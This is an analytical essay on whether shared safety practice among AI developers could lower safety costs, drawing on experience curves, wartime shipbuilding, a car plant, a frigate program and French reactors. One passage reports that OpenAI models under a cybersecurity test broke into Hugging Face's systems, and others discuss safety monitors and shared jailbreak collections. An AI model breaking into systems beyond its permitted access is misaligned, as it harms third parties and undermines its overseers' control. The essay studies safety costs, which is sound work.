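# Can standardized safety practice across AI labs produce cumulative learning rather than ratcheting costs?

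## Experience curves and the cost of AI safety work

An experience curve shows how the unit cost of a task changes with the total number of times firms have done it. For aircraft, ships, semiconductors and many other products, the curve slopes down, so the hundredth unit costs less than the tenth. Nuclear power stations are the best-known exception, since in some countries later reactors cost more than earlier ones. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (developers, or labs) now do a good deal of safety work, meaning the tests, safeguards and reviews that accompany a model's release. Much of this work is similar from one company to the next, and several developers want to do more of it in common. Whether that would make it cheaper depends both on how much a company saves by repeating a fixed piece of work and on how fast the amount of required work grows.

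### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published the first such curve in 1936. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts how Wright plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence and got a falling curve, which became a straight line on logarithmic axes. There was not much data behind it. One series had fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. But a straight line on logarithmic axes implies a specific formula, and that formula, now called Wright's law, went on to fit data from shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors:

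*u = u₁ × E^(−b)*

Here *u* is the cost of the latest unit, *u₁* the cost of the first, *E* the number of units the firm has made so far, and *b* a constant that determines how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of *E* multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). The traditional figure for aircraft is 20%, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. In Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), the eighth plane takes 80% as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80% as much as the fiftieth.

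Unit cost when the first unit costs 100:

| Units completed | Learning rate 10% | Learning rate 20% | Learning rate 28% | Learning rate −8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 108 |
| 4 | 81 | 64 | 52 | 117 |
| 8 | 73 | 51 | 37 | 126 |
| 16 | 66 | 41 | 27 | 136 |
| 32 | 59 | 33 | 19 | 147 |

(Wright's own hypothesis concerned the average labor cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. The formula above uses the latest unit instead. After the first few units, the two versions fall at nearly the same rate per doubling.)

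The 28% column roughly matches a real case, the B-17 bomber that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. Mishina reports that the first five planes of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Fitting Wright's formula to the monthly data gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling. The price that the government paid fell much less, from $242,200 to $144,824, because materials made up most of the cost of an airplane and practice at building planes does not make materials cheaper. A learning rate therefore applies only to the cost it was measured on. Staff hours per safety test could drop steeply while the cost of computing hardly changes.

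Learning rates also vary widely between firms and industries. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which unit cost after a doubling of cumulative experience ranged from 55% to 108% of its previous level, equivalent to learning rates from 45% down to −8%. The −8% case, shown in the last column of the table, is an example of negative learning, which means a rise in unit cost as cumulative experience grows, whatever its cause.

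Wright had several reasons for expecting the cost of airframes to fall as more were built. Workers become more proficient and are disrupted by fewer changes. The firm spreads machine setup time over more units, and better tooling and standard procedures let it use less skilled labor. Most of these effects depend on the task staying the same, which is the basis for hoping that standardization could lower the cost of AI safety work as it did for airframes.

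Costs can fall as experience accumulates without experience being the cause. If a certain test gets 20% cheaper each year because chips get cheaper, and a lab's cumulative number of tests happens to double every year, a plot of cost against experience will show a 20% learning rate even though nobody has learned anything. Clancy makes this argument about solar panels in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Mishina adds that cumulative output and the rate of output usually rise together, so statistics alone can seldom separate learning from economies of scale. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer addressed the problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when demand was driven by the war rather than by falling prices. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have continued anyway. Computing for AI gets cheaper every year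 regardless of what safety teams do, so it would be rash to credit learning with more than part of any fall in the cost of safety work.

### What safety work costs a developer

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployed models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven include security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. These thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

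Each of these adds expense. Thresholds require tests, and a serious test of whether a model helps novices with biology may need hired experts and human volunteers. Safeguards need engineers to build them and computing power to run them. Oversight requires documents and meetings. A halt delays development, which may be the largest expense of all when developers are racing each other. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now makes part of this work a legal duty by requiring large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework.

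The clearest recent figures come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then tightened its research environments, which it said had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing as the inference (running a model rather than training it) that it monitored, though OpenAI noted that this figure varies substantially between workloads.

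OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, but a chip running a monitor cannot also serve a customer or train a model. Gan (2026) presents an economic model of this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, extra computing for safety research must come from either customers or capabilities research, and it delays new capabilities only if it comes from capabilities research. The effect of an hour of safety computing can therefore depend on what the developer gives up for it, even when the electricity bill is the same.

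### What labs can share, and through whom

Developers can share evaluation protocols, design standards and incident reports. An evaluation protocol is a fixed procedure for testing a model. It specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, the computing budget, the number of runs and the scoring. A design standard is an agreed specification for building or documenting a system, a safeguard or a safety process. An incident report describes a failure or near miss. Sending one to a competitor is meant to produce incident learning, which is a change of practice in response to a failure at one's own or another organization.

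NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notices to a government body. It uses "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction. A lab might describe the same event in both, but a formal notice can have legal consequences that a confidential message to another lab's security team does not.

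The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) groups its work into best practices, support for research and information sharing. Its technical reports on risk management are the closest to design standards. Through the AI Safety Fund, it has helped allocate more than $10 million for research, including some for new tests such as the Virology Capability Test. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards.

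Three of the members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a more formal standards body. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body will reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokers. The companies hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

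Independent evaluators such as METR and government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST work outside the companies. The evaluators want a larger role. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called on every frontier developer to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, which would publish their disagreements. The signatories were asking for more safety work per model, not for the existing work to be done at lower cost.

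### Scope times unit cost

The distinction fits in one line:

*safety cost per release = scope × unit cost*

Scope is the amount of safety work required for one release, including the number of tests, controls, documents and reviews and how demanding each is. Unit cost is the cost of a fixed piece of that work. Experience affects unit cost, while accidents, new capabilities, regulators and concerns within the company mostly affect scope. The total cost of safety work for a release falls only when unit cost falls faster than scope grows.

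OpenAI's August 2026 changes to its monitoring were largely changes of scope. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The new rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. On August 7 OpenAI extended the rule to every use of tools by its unreleased model Astra. If its engineers halved the overhead of monitoring, from 20% to 10%, while the amount of monitored work tripled, the total cost of monitoring would still rise by half.

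The following example shows how falling unit cost and growing scope combine. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a learning rate for AI safety work. If the learning rate is 20% and a lab's cumulative experience doubles every year, unit cost falls by 20% a year. If scope also grows by a fraction *g* each year, the cost of a release is multiplied by 0.8 × (1 + *g*) annually, so it falls only when *g* is below 25%. With scope growing at 10% a year, the cost of a release falls by 12% a year. With scope growing at 50%, it rises by 20% a year, even though unit cost is still falling.

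An observer who saw only the total in that last case would diagnose negative learning, and would be right under the definition above if they counted each release as one unit. But the cause would be a ratchet, a process in which companies or regulators add requirements after events or new findings and seldom remove them. A ratchet may not need fixing, since the added work may be worthwhile, but if it does, the remedy has little in common with the one for an incompetent safety team.

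New tests also raise the total cost by more than they raise the number of tests. In the table's 20% column, a test that a lab has run 16 times costs 41, and one it has never run costs 100. Ten familiar tests therefore cost 410, and adding two unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty raises the number of tests by 20% and the total cost by 49%. The new tests become cheaper as the lab repeats them, but if new requirements keep arriving, some of the work will always be at its most expensive. This seems likely to happen often in AI safety, since each jump in capability tends to bring dangers that earlier tests did not cover.

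### What pooling can and cannot do

So far each lab has learned alone. With sharing, the *E* in Wright's formula becomes effective experience:

*effective experience = own experience + θ × rivals' experience − what the firm has forgotten*

The fraction θ measures spillover, the share of one firm's experience that lowers another firm's costs. It is 0 when rivals' experience is useless to the firm and 1 when it is as useful as the firm's own. Forgetting is the loss of usable experience through time, staff turnover or a change of design. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found evidence of forgetting in the production of a Lockheed airliner.

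Suppose five labs have equal experience, a 20% learning rate, and no forgetting. If they pool everything (θ = 1), each lab's effective experience is multiplied by five, and unit cost falls to 5^(−0.32), or about 0.60, of its former level, a saving of about 40%. If a rival's experience counts for only a third of a lab's own, effective experience rises by a factor of 1 + 4/3, and the saving is about 24%.

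These savings are large, but each lab gets them only once. In year *t*, a lab on its own has experience *E₀* × 2^t, and a lab in the full pool has 5 × *E₀* × 2^t. The ratio of their unit costs is 5^(−b) every year, because 2^t cancels. Pooling therefore lowers the whole cost curve without changing its slope, and both labs keep cutting unit cost by 20% a year. Full pooling adds the equivalent of about 2.3 doublings of experience, which in this example puts each lab a little over two years ahead of where it would be alone.

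The table below shows the cost of a release after five years of pooling, if a release cost 100 just before pooling began.

| Yearly growth of scope | No pooling | Rivals' experience counts for a third | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| 10% | 53 | 40 | 31 |
| 25% | 100 | 76 | 60 |
| 50% | 249 | 189 | 148 |
| 100% | 1,049 | 798 | 625 |

The answer changes far more down each column than across each row. If scope grows at 50% a year, it cancels the saving from full pooling in under three years. A one-time increase in scope could have the same effect if a common standard requires every lab to take on every other lab's requirements. An increase of 68% would cancel the benefit of full pooling, and 31% would be enough in the weaker case.

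The true savings would probably be smaller still. Labs already learn from each other through published papers and through staff who change employers. If θ is a third before any agreement, full pooling saves a further 22%, not 40%. Some of the fall in unit cost may also come from sources that pooling doesn't affect, such as cheaper chips. If only half of the yearly fall comes from experience, as in the wartime data of Lafond and colleagues, full pooling saves about 23% even if θ starts at zero.

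However, sharing might do more than add up experience. In the pool, a small lab whose rivals gain experience faster than it does would start with lower costs, and those costs would also fall faster. Common procedures could also raise the learning rate by giving engineers fewer changes to cope with, as Wright thought they did on the factory floor. Lapré describes a study of hospitals adopting a new kind of heart surgery, in which learning curves differed most between hospitals where performance relied on tacit knowledge, the kind that people do not write down. This suggests that a written protocol might transfer some parts of a safety team's skill to another lab quite well and other parts hardly at all. Either effect would need evidence beyond the arithmetic of pooling.

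### Comparing like with like

This accounting works only if the quality of assurance, the justified confidence that a model is safe enough to release, stays the same. A lab that runs each task in a protocol five times instead of ten halves its computing bill. If it measures cost per completed protocol, it will record a 50% fall without having learned anything. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that part of the shipyards' measured productivity gain came from lower quality. Conversely, Boeing's later B-17s were better airplanes than the early ones, so the fall in their price understates what the company had learned.

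The quality of a safety test is harder to judge than the quality of a ship. A bad weld eventually cracks, but a test that misses a dangerous ability gives the same result as a test of a model that has none. Researchers could partly check for this by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many a cheaper version of the test still catches.

The other obstacle is that no developer appears to have published data on what its safety work costs over several years. The closest available figure covers only July 13 to 20, when Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Anthropic released the estimate in September 2026 as one of several possible public metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also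 cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the share does not represent the whole effort, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

Even a long series of such shares would be easy to misread, because a flat share can hide rapid growth in spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research computing also grows fourfold a year and safety keeps a constant 6% of it, spending on safety computing quadruples every year.

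Labs could keep better records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all of its computing in chip-hours, labeled by type of work, and publish totals. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a log that separated out monitoring and safety tests would also provide the computing part of a cost series with little extra work. It would leave out staff time, documentation and delay. It would also need a count of the tests and controls behind each total, because a rise in chip-hours could mean either that a lab has become less efficient or that it has started to check more.

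## What ships and aircraft show about learning, quality and forgetting

American shipyards of the Second World War left figures for both cost and quality, but AI developers have no such records yet. Economists have argued over the shipyard figures since 1945, and they disagree about how much of the fall in cost came from learning and how quickly the yards forgot what they had learned.

### The Liberty ships

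In 1941 the U.S. Maritime Commission began a program to build cargo ships to one standard design, the Liberty ship. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, by far the largest production run of a single ship design, according to Thompson. In a new production method, workers welded steel into large sections in a prefabrication area, and cranes lifted the sections onto the ways (the berths where a hull takes shape) for final assembly. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints. After a launch, the yard usually laid the next keel on the empty way within a day.

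The California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles took 1.73 million labor hours and 273 days to build its first ship. Its last Liberty took about 475,000 hours and 48 days. The cost to the Commission fell less steeply, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. The other large yards had similar histories.

Labor per Liberty ship at the four largest yards, in thousands of hours:

| Yard | Liberty ships | First ship | Last ship | Record ship | Implied fall per doubling |
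|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 1,735 | 475 | 406 | 14% |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 | 13% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199 | 465 | 412 | 11% |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058 | 530 | 294 | 8% |

The last column applies Wright's formula to only the first and last ships. It understates the best performance because at every yard the last ship took more labor than the record ship (80% more at Oregon).

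Searle published the first analysis in 1945, using data from individual yards, and found that labor per ship fell by 12% to 24% with each doubling of output. Rapping (1965) tried to separate experience from other causes with an equation, fitted to fifteen yards, that related a yard's monthly deliveries to its number of ways, its hours of labor, its cumulative output and the calendar date. With the same ways and hours, a doubling of cumulative output was associated with 11% to 34% more output. The date made no significant difference, which seemed to rule out a general improvement in technology. Because many yards built the same design, the program looked close to a controlled experiment, and the economist Robert Lucas later called it "the best evidence I know of" on productivity growth on the job.

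### Cranes, unfinished yards and bad welds

Thompson reexamined the records in the National Archives and concluded that the experiment had been much less clean than it looked. The study has a 1997 draft and a version published in 2001, and the claim is bolder in the draft.

It mainly criticizes Rapping's measure of capital. The number of ways at a yard hardly changed during the war, but the equipment around them did. At Calship, the Commission's first two approvals, for 14 ways and the plant to support them, made up only about a third of the investment it eventually authorized. It approved a bigger prefabrication plant after the yard had laid nineteen keels, and larger cranes after fifty. Investment and cumulative output therefore rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. When Thompson replaced cumulative output with cumulative investment in Rapping's equation, the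 coefficient rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. An analysis that left out the added equipment would therefore have attributed its effect to experience.

The timing of investment at Calship suggests that it was a response to demand for ships, rather than a result of managers learning from experience which cranes to buy. The big approvals followed new orders for ships, after Pearl Harbor and again after heavy losses to torpedoes in the Atlantic in 1942. Officials justified the spending as a way to deliver more ships sooner.

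The yards were also incomplete when they started building ships. Calship laid its first keel while much of the yard was still under construction, so crews built the early ships largely by hand on the slipways. The twentieth ship took 157 days from keel to delivery, while the twenty-first, begun only two weeks later, took 119. A gain that sudden seems to have come more from equipment starting to work than from practice.

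The ships also had quality problems. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* split in two while moored in calm water in Oregon. By June 1946, 103 Liberty vessels had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had suffered less serious ones that could have grown, together about 15% of the fleet. Investigators found poor supervision and bonus payments for fast work. Some welders had laid unfused metal in a joint and covered it with a thin weld, a fraud that saved time but left the joint weak.

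Fast production predicted fractures. Among Calship ships begun before May 1943, the model in the draft puts the probability of a fracture near zero for a ship that took 1.25 million hours of direct labor, and at almost a third for one that took 350,000. Then the Commission ordered design changes at all yards, based on a board of investigation's research into the failures. For a ship with the same 350,000 hours, the estimated probability dropped to about one in ten. The common design had exposed every yard to the same weaknesses, but it also meant that one set of corrections could reach them all. (Supervision of welding may have improved in the same months, so the design changes may not deserve all the credit.)

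The authorities had accepted some loss of quality in advance. Early in 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told inspectors and yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than full durability. That choice was defensible while submarines were sinking ships in the Atlantic, but the labor saved by accepting lower quality does not count as learning.

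By the draft's estimate, lower quality accounted for surprisingly little of the gain. Thompson assumed that a serious fracture took a ship out of service for two months and required 150,000 hours of repair, and that a lesser one took it out for a month and required 50,000 hours. The expected loss then never exceeded 3% of the labor required for the first ship. The share is higher for later ships because they took less labor to build. On the same assumptions, a one-in-three chance of fracture means an expected loss of about 32,000 hours, which is 9% of the labor in a 350,000-hour ship. The calculation also leaves out the lives of the crew. Safety work is meant to protect against rare and severe failures, so repair hours would be an even worse measure of the harm from a missed defect there.

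### How much learning remains

The 1997 draft ends with a breakdown of Calship's gains that leaves almost nothing for learning to explain. Completing the yard accounts for a 45% fall in hours per ship and later investment for a 70% fall, partly offset by a 30% rise as employment grew. On average, only about 5% of the reduction remains unexplained.

The evidence doesn't support the draft's assumption that the whole gain over the first twenty ships came from finishing the yard. Output doubled more than four times over those ships, about half of all the doublings in Calship's Liberty program, and an experience curve predicts the steepest fall per ship at the start. A learning rate of 13% would produce the same 45% fall without any new equipment. A mixture of learning and finishing the yard seems more likely than either alone.

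The estimate for later investment has a related weakness. Because the capital records were imprecise, Thompson used cumulative output and the date to predict the yard's actual capital. This works only if experience had no direct effect on labor hours, which was the question at issue. If experience did reduce hours, the method would count the reduction as an effect of capital. The estimate implies that doubling capital cuts labor per ship by about two-thirds, which seems like too large an effect for cranes and welding machines.

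The published version is more moderate and safer to rely on. Thompson reports there that estimates of learning are sensitive to the capital data and that part of the measured gain came from reduced quality. The yards probably learned, but by less than Searle's and Rapping's figures suggest, and nobody can say by exactly how much.

A group of AI developers whose tests became cheaper would face the same uncertainty. Sharing their testing software would give other labs most of the saving if better software had produced it, but much less if the saving came from the judgment of people who had run the tests many times. To tell these cases apart, the labs would need to record when they changed their tools as well as how test costs changed over time.

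### Learning from other yards

Improvements also spread between yards. Vice Admiral Howard Vickery of the Maritime Commission visited each yard and told it what others were doing better, and Thompson notes that he often suggested new equipment. The yards had a single customer that could see inside all of them and wanted them all to succeed. AI developers compete for customers, and no one in Vickery's position passes improvements between them.

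Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the same program and found that yards that started later were more productive at the start than the early yards had been. Once a yard was running, however, it did not seem to benefit from what the others were learning. This matches the one-time head start in the pooling example.

Thornton and Thompson (2001) used data on more types of ship and reached a somewhat more favorable result. When a yard built a given design, experience with other designs or at other yards contributed a good deal to its productivity, perhaps more than its own repetition of that design did. But yards got only a small benefit from each other's work.

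A small spillover can add up when there are many firms. Suppose that all 16 yards had equal experience, and that a yard learned 5% as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one of its own. The other 15 yards would then add 75% to each yard's effective experience, which at a learning rate of 20% would lower its unit cost by about 16%. With the same spillover and learning rate, five AI developers would each gain only 20% in effective experience and lower their unit costs by about 6%. With so few firms, sharing has to transfer a large part of each firm's experience to reduce costs much.

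### A car plant with fixed equipment and independent audits

A modern factory provides better evidence that learning can be real. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant during a production year. The automaker had just redesigned the car and reorganized the plant, so much of the work was new. The plant's equipment then stayed essentially fixed, which removes the main problem with the Liberty ship evidence. The study measured defects instead of labor hours, so less careful work could not explain a fall if the plant counted defects honestly.

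Defects fell from about 70 per car in August to about 20 per car eight weeks later, then gradually to around 10. Each doubling of cumulative output reduced them by about 19%. After accounting for output, the economists found no further improvement from time alone.

Part of this record depended on workers reporting problems, and they might have reported fewer as the year went on. But the automaker also audited 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, examining hundreds of details on each and scoring the faults by severity. Average audit scores also fell by about 70% over the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest. Cars with more recorded defects later cost the company more in warranty claims.

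An AI developer could copy most of this arrangement, although it has no close equivalent to warranty claims. People who had not run a safety test could repeat a random sample of its runs with more time and effort, and count what the original runs had missed. If the cost per test fell while the number of misses stayed level, the developer would have good evidence of learning.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning had become part of the plant and its organization, such as its equipment and ways of working. Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who trained by watching the first shift for a week. If the learning had been mainly in the first workers' own knowledge and skill, the new workers should have started with far more defects. They started at or below the first shift's current rate, and over the year they averaged 5% to 10%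 fewer defects. Absences also had little effect on quality. The study cannot entirely rule out that the first shift passed on its skill during that week, but that would not explain why the new workers did better.

The plant had more trouble with new variants of the car. Seventeen weeks into the year, it began making a second variant, which shared its basic frame and engine with the first but had different parts and assembly steps. Defects on the second variant started well above the current level on the first and took four weeks to fall to that level. A third variant never caught up, and over the last twelve weeks it still averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for the others. While the plant was starting production of the third variant, a specialized version of the first, defects on the first rose by almost 30%. The economists suspect that solving the third variant's problems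 took resources away from the first, the variant most like it.

The plant's methods carried over to new people much better than to new products. That is encouraging for a lab worried about losing staff, but less so for one that releases a very different model every few months. Written instructions for running a test, scoring the answers and storing the results can outlast the people who wrote them, but knowing which prompts bring out a particular model's full ability may be of little use with its successor. A team that builds a new test just before a release may also do its familiar tests worse for a few weeks.

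### Forgetting

Economists usually model forgetting by letting a fixed fraction of experience survive each period:

*Eₜ = δ × (Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁)*

Here *E* is the usable experience at the start of a period, *q* is output in that period, and δ is the fraction of experience the firm retains from one period to the next. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the formula gives ordinary cumulative output. If δ is below 1, a firm with constant output eventually forgets as fast as it learns, so its experience levels off at *δq / (1 − δ)* and its unit cost stops falling.

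The best-known estimate of forgetting is pessimistic. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that a shipyard kept only about 75% of its experience from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year. At that rate, a yard with steady output would never have more than three months' worth of usable experience, and a lab that ran a test every six months and did nothing similar in between would keep about 18% of its experience by the next run.

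Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner from the 1970s. Lockheed's output slumped in the middle of that decade, and the labor needed for each plane rose even though the total number built kept growing. An ordinary experience curve can't explain this, because cumulative output never falls, but a curve that includes forgetting can. By Benkard's estimate, Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience a month, or nearly 40% a year. That was far slower than in the shipyards but still expensive for a company with few orders. Lockheed sold the plane for less than it cost to build for essentially the whole 14-year production run.

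A third estimate, from the car plant, is that 3% to 7% of experience was lost each week. Without new production, 3% to 20% of the initial experience would remain after 45 weeks. But adding forgetting to the equation hardly improved its fit to the data, so this is weak evidence that so much was lost.

The shipyard figure has not held up well either. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better archival data, accounted for the mix of ships at each yard, and found that the rate of forgetting was much smaller than earlier studies had reported, and possibly zero. The history of Calship suggests why the mix matters. Until April 1943 the yard built only standard Liberty ships. It then added tankers and later other types, and its labor hours became erratic while it was building the tankers. If an economist treats different types of ship as one product, the difficulty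 of starting to build a new type looks like lost skill on the old one.

The remedy depends on whether experience was lost because of forgetting or because the product changed. If people left or months passed between jobs, it may help to keep the team together and practice between releases. If the product changed, the same people can remember everything and still be slow. Benkard found that only some of Lockheed's experience carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next. In AI safety work the product changes often, so design change is probably the greater threat to usable experience. A lab can limit the loss by separating the parts of a test that depend on a particular model from those that do not, and by writing down the reasons for each step so that a later team can tell whether the step depends on the model.

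### The Constellation-class frigate

Reusing a proven design should preserve experience, and the U.S. Navy tried this approach in 2020 with its new Constellation class. It chose a modified version of an Italian frigate and signed a contract for one ship with options for nine more, according to the U.S. Navy's *Constellation Class*. The Navy planned to buy 20 eventually. Many of the ship's weapons and sensors were already used on other American ships.

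The Navy then changed the design to meet its own requirements. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that this took more effort than they had expected, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes changes well beyond the limited ones originally planned. By July 2025 the ship's estimated weight had grown by more than 1,100 metric tons. To offset some of this growth, the Navy and the shipbuilder considered removing redundant systems and reducing firefighting capacity, which would have made the ship less able to survive damage.

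The requirements also kept changing. Senator Roger Wicker said in 2024 that almost 70% of them had changed since the contract, according to Sandboxx's *The Navy may never build any Constellation-class frigates*. TWZ's *Constellation Class Frigate Program Cancelled By Navy Secretary (Updated)* reported that the expected cost of a ship rose from about $1 billion or less to around $1.4 billion.

Besides changing a proven design, the Navy made the mistake of letting construction begin in August 2022, before the design was complete. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) reported that the first ship was three years behind schedule. Auditors also found that the program measured design progress largely by how many documents it had finished, with too little regard for their quality. The Navy later agreed to count a document only after approving it. In September 2025, three years after construction began, the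 functional design was still only 87% complete. A safety team that reports how many tests and forms it has completed could mislead its managers in the same way.

In November 2025 the Navy cut the Constellation class from 20 ships to two. By July 2026, GAO reported, both remaining ships were under review for termination and the Navy had told the shipbuilder, Fincantieri, to pause orders for materials. When Fincantieri sought a new frigate contract that September, the Navy was again looking for production-ready foreign designs, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate*.

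In this case, growing scope used up the savings that reuse was supposed to bring. This isn't evidence of negative learning in building frigates, because the yard never finished one. A lab could do the same with a shared evaluation protocol by changing its tools, prompts and scoring until little of the original remained. The lab would pay for the adaptation, and other labs' experience with the protocol would no longer help it much.

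The Navy is taking a different approach with its next frigate, the FF(X), which is based on an existing Coast Guard cutter. Officials say they will leave the hull and main shipboard systems unchanged. They can do so because they have given the ship a narrower mission, among the less demanding ones in the fleet. A developer can likewise keep the cost of a safety test down by leaving the test unchanged, but only while it still covers the dangers of the model being tested.

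## Why repeated nuclear designs became dearer in some countries and cheaper in others

Builders construct nuclear power stations mostly on site, over many years, while a safety regulator checks the work. Even so, several countries have built the same reactor design repeatedly. Later reactors cost far more than earlier ones in the United States and moderately more in France, but seem to have cost less in South Korea and China. The hardware was often much the same, so much of the difference between countries probably comes from how each one organized the work around it.

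Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, the construction cost without interest, as if the plant were built in one night. The figures below are overnight costs per kilowatt of capacity.

### France: one builder, six versions

France looked like an ideal place for learning. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered 58 pressurized water reactors in large batches, managed their construction and then ran them. The first reactors followed a tested American design from Westinghouse. Boiteux, who headed EDF in the 1970s, stopped engineers from changing that design to improve it. His position was "right now, we change nothing," so good ideas had to wait for the next batch of reactors.

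For decades outsiders did not know what France's reactors had cost. In 2000 a government report disclosed the program's yearly spending, but not the cost of each reactor. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, used those totals, the public construction dates and an assumed pattern of spending over a project to estimate how much capacity each year's money had bought. By this estimate, the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones. Other assumptions about timing gave factors between 3 and 4.2. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, describes this as a case of "negative learning by doing."

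In 2012 the French audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published the actual cost of each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compared these costs with Grubler's estimates and found the estimates accurate for the first reactors but much too high for the last. His method was weakest for the last reactors because EDF was building so little by then that a small error in allocating money made a large difference per kilowatt. In 2010 euros, the first pair cost 836 per kilowatt and the last cost 1,251, only 1.5 times as much. Over 29 pairs, that is a rise of about 9% each time the number of pairs built doubled, instead of the 29% implied by Grubler's estimates.

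It is fair to say that French construction costs roughly doubled. The factor of 1.5 is low because it depends on ending the series with the Civaux reactors. The pair before them, at Chooz, cost 1,635 euros per kilowatt, almost twice as much as the first pair. *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) adds engineering expenses that EDF supplied, and reports that French costs rose from 920 euros per kilowatt in 1980 to 2,200 in 2000.

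Most of the rise came when EDF moved from one version of the reactor to the next:

| Type | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Average construction time (months) | Average overnight cost (2010 euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 874 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1,066 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1,124 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1,276 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1,219 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 1,443 |

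(The construction times are Grubler's. The costs are simple averages of the audited figures for each pair.)

Within a reactor type, costs were flatter and sometimes fell. The last CP2 pair cost 13% less than the first, the last P4 pair 16% less, and the second N4 pair 23% less. CP1 costs showed no clear trend, and CP0 costs rose slightly. Some of the savings may come only from counting a series' design costs in its first pair.

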